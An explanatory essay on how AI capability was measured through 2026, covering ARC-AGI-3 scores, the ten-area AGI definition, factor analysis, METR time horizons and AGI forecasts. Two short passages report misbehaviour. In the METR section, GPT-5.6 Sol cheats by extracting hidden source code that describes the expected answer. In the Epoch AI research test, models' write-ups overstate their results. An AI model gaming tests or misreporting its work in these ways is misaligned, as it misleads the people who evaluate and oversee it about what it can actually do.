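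In spring 2026, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A common failure was to understand the immediate effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The change of baseline may have raised the scores a little, but it can't explain such a large increase.

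These top scores depend on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
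| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because every model gets the same software. Results with the adapter are a better guide to what a customer could get from each model. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

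AI was still far more expensive than human players. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rate, excluding bonuses.

ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance. A household robot also has to explore and plan, but cups slip, people move things, and nobody has defined exactly when a kitchen is tidy. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, according to Faisal.

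### Ten areas of mental ability

The ten-area profile of GPT-5, whose average hid a zero for memory, comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Hendrycks and colleagues. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how mental skills correlate across people. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

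| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score is 57%, one point below the figure Fourati cites. It gained 30 points over GPT-4, including 13 in mathematics and reasoning combined, but none in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means it couldn't keep what it had learned for a later session.

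Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every area the same weight. A system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new, but a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold almost any job. Developers can compensate by giving the model more text to read at once or letting it search stored documents, which Reynolds regards as faking memory.

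The profile is also old, and today's models would probably score much higher on reasoning and vision. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores, which suggests that nobody had published a newer profile.

The test in the same paper omits physical skills. The psychologist Kevin McGrew listed 16 broad human abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movements, and skill in controlling the body. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. If all 16 had equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%. A system that scored 100% on the existing test would reach only about 63%.

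### Learning during use

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Anything the model learns during a task exists only in its context, the text it can read at that moment, and is lost when the session ends unless software saves it. Developers have made the most progress by improving what the software saves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI tested it in July 2026 with settings like those of the provider adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The model hadn't changed, so the original test had measured its memory as well as its reasoning.

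*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns by keeping files. It tests a guess about a game's rules with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It can still read these files after its context fills up and it has to start a new one. The agent scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of computing, and none of its weights were trained on the test games.

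Another approach is to keep updating an agent's weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from May 2026 whose learned weights carry over from one game to the next. It scored 63.1% on public games, which developers can study and practise on beforehand, so its score can't be compared with results on hidden games.

Notes work well for facts, such as which cupboard the plates go in, but physical skills are hard to put into words, so a robot probably has to change its weights to get better at them with practice. The ARC-AGI-3 results also come from runs lasting hours, whereas a new employee keeps learning for months.

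### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, and researchers have since looked for one in language models. They use factor analysis, which in its simplest form assumes that

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, measured in standard deviations from the average. The model's general ability is $g_i$, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else.

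If the "everything else" parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit exactly. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor explains, and these shares average about 65% here.

Studies disagree about how many factors explain the differences in language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The answer depends partly on which models and tests the researchers include, and both studies predate the current models.

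A common factor doesn't mean that one ability explains all the scores. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Newer language models likewise tend to have more training, better data and better methods, so their scores would rise together even if the skills were separate.

The factor also describes only the tests in the analysis. If all of them are language tests, nobody can calculate a loading for gripping a pan. That loading might be high, or it might be only 0.3, in which case a model one standard deviation higher on the factor would be 0.3 standard deviations better at gripping. To find out, researchers would need scores for many robot systems on both language and physical tests.

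Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on a closely related one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, according to ARC Prize, though different setups may explain some of the gap.

### How long a task can AI finish?

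METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares abilities by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has an even chance of completing. If the horizon is $h$ and a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is roughly

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

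where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 0.6$, a typical value for software tasks, a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete about 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute ones.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Domain | Time horizon, early 2025 | Time to double |
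|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 4 months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 8-fold. Driving was therefore improving far more slowly than software work. The driving figure covers only Tesla's system, though, and may not apply to driverless taxis such as Waymo's.

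Computer use was about two years behind the leading group. Poor tools may have been part of the problem, since OSWorld attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. The method didn't work for videos because longer videos weren't much harder. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

METR warns that the estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR had to estimate them. Real work is also usually harder than a benchmark, and the data provide little information about management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR listed RLBench, the simulated robot-arm test, only as a possible future experiment, so the comparison doesn't cover handling objects.

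METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of every two-hour job. The human experts were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might have finished much sooner.

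METR's main set of software tasks is no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

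### Research and office work

A program can check the answers to most of these tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that evaluations of research ability share this limitation, and that success on narrow tasks has led people to speculate that AI will soon automate AI research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether AI agents can invent. The agents had to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the technique, even though they already knew about it.

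This standard is demanding because Epoch AI chose an idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers wouldn't have come up with it either. The test also used only one idea, so the percentages could be quite different with a different one.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they show that an agent can run a whole project without reaching an acceptable conclusion.

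Agents can still speed up human researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Running time is easy to measure, so the gain may be smaller on work without a clear target.

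Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks to a usable standard. A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee. A research group's office work is a small sample of the world's jobs, but the result is a better guide to them than a puzzle score.

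### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI differ by more than 20 years, partly because, like the forecasts for humanoids, they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
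| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Institute's dates apply only if the milestone arrives by 2100. Including the possibility that it arrives after 2100 or never would make the medians later.

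The word "every" also makes the Institute's milestone hard to reach. If AI surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not the best tenth of therapists, it wouldn't have reached the milestone. Replacing AI researchers requires success in only one field, and much of its work involves software and experiments that a computer can score.

Timing also explains some of the difference. The Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and before most of the year's famous proofs. The AI Futures Project published its forecast six months later. The group had previously expected AI to take longer, and changed its view mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

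That is evidence of faster research, but a tool that nearly doubles a researcher's speed doesn't necessarily replace the researcher. Epoch AI's test of invention suggests that the models of mid-2026 were still far from replacing researchers. The result doesn't rule out that models will do so in 2027, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect in less than six months.

The Institute's milestone excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so AI could reach it before a robot can reliably clean a kitchen. AI that can replace AI researchers might help design better robots and ways to train them, but engineers would still have to build each new robot hand and test it in the physical world.
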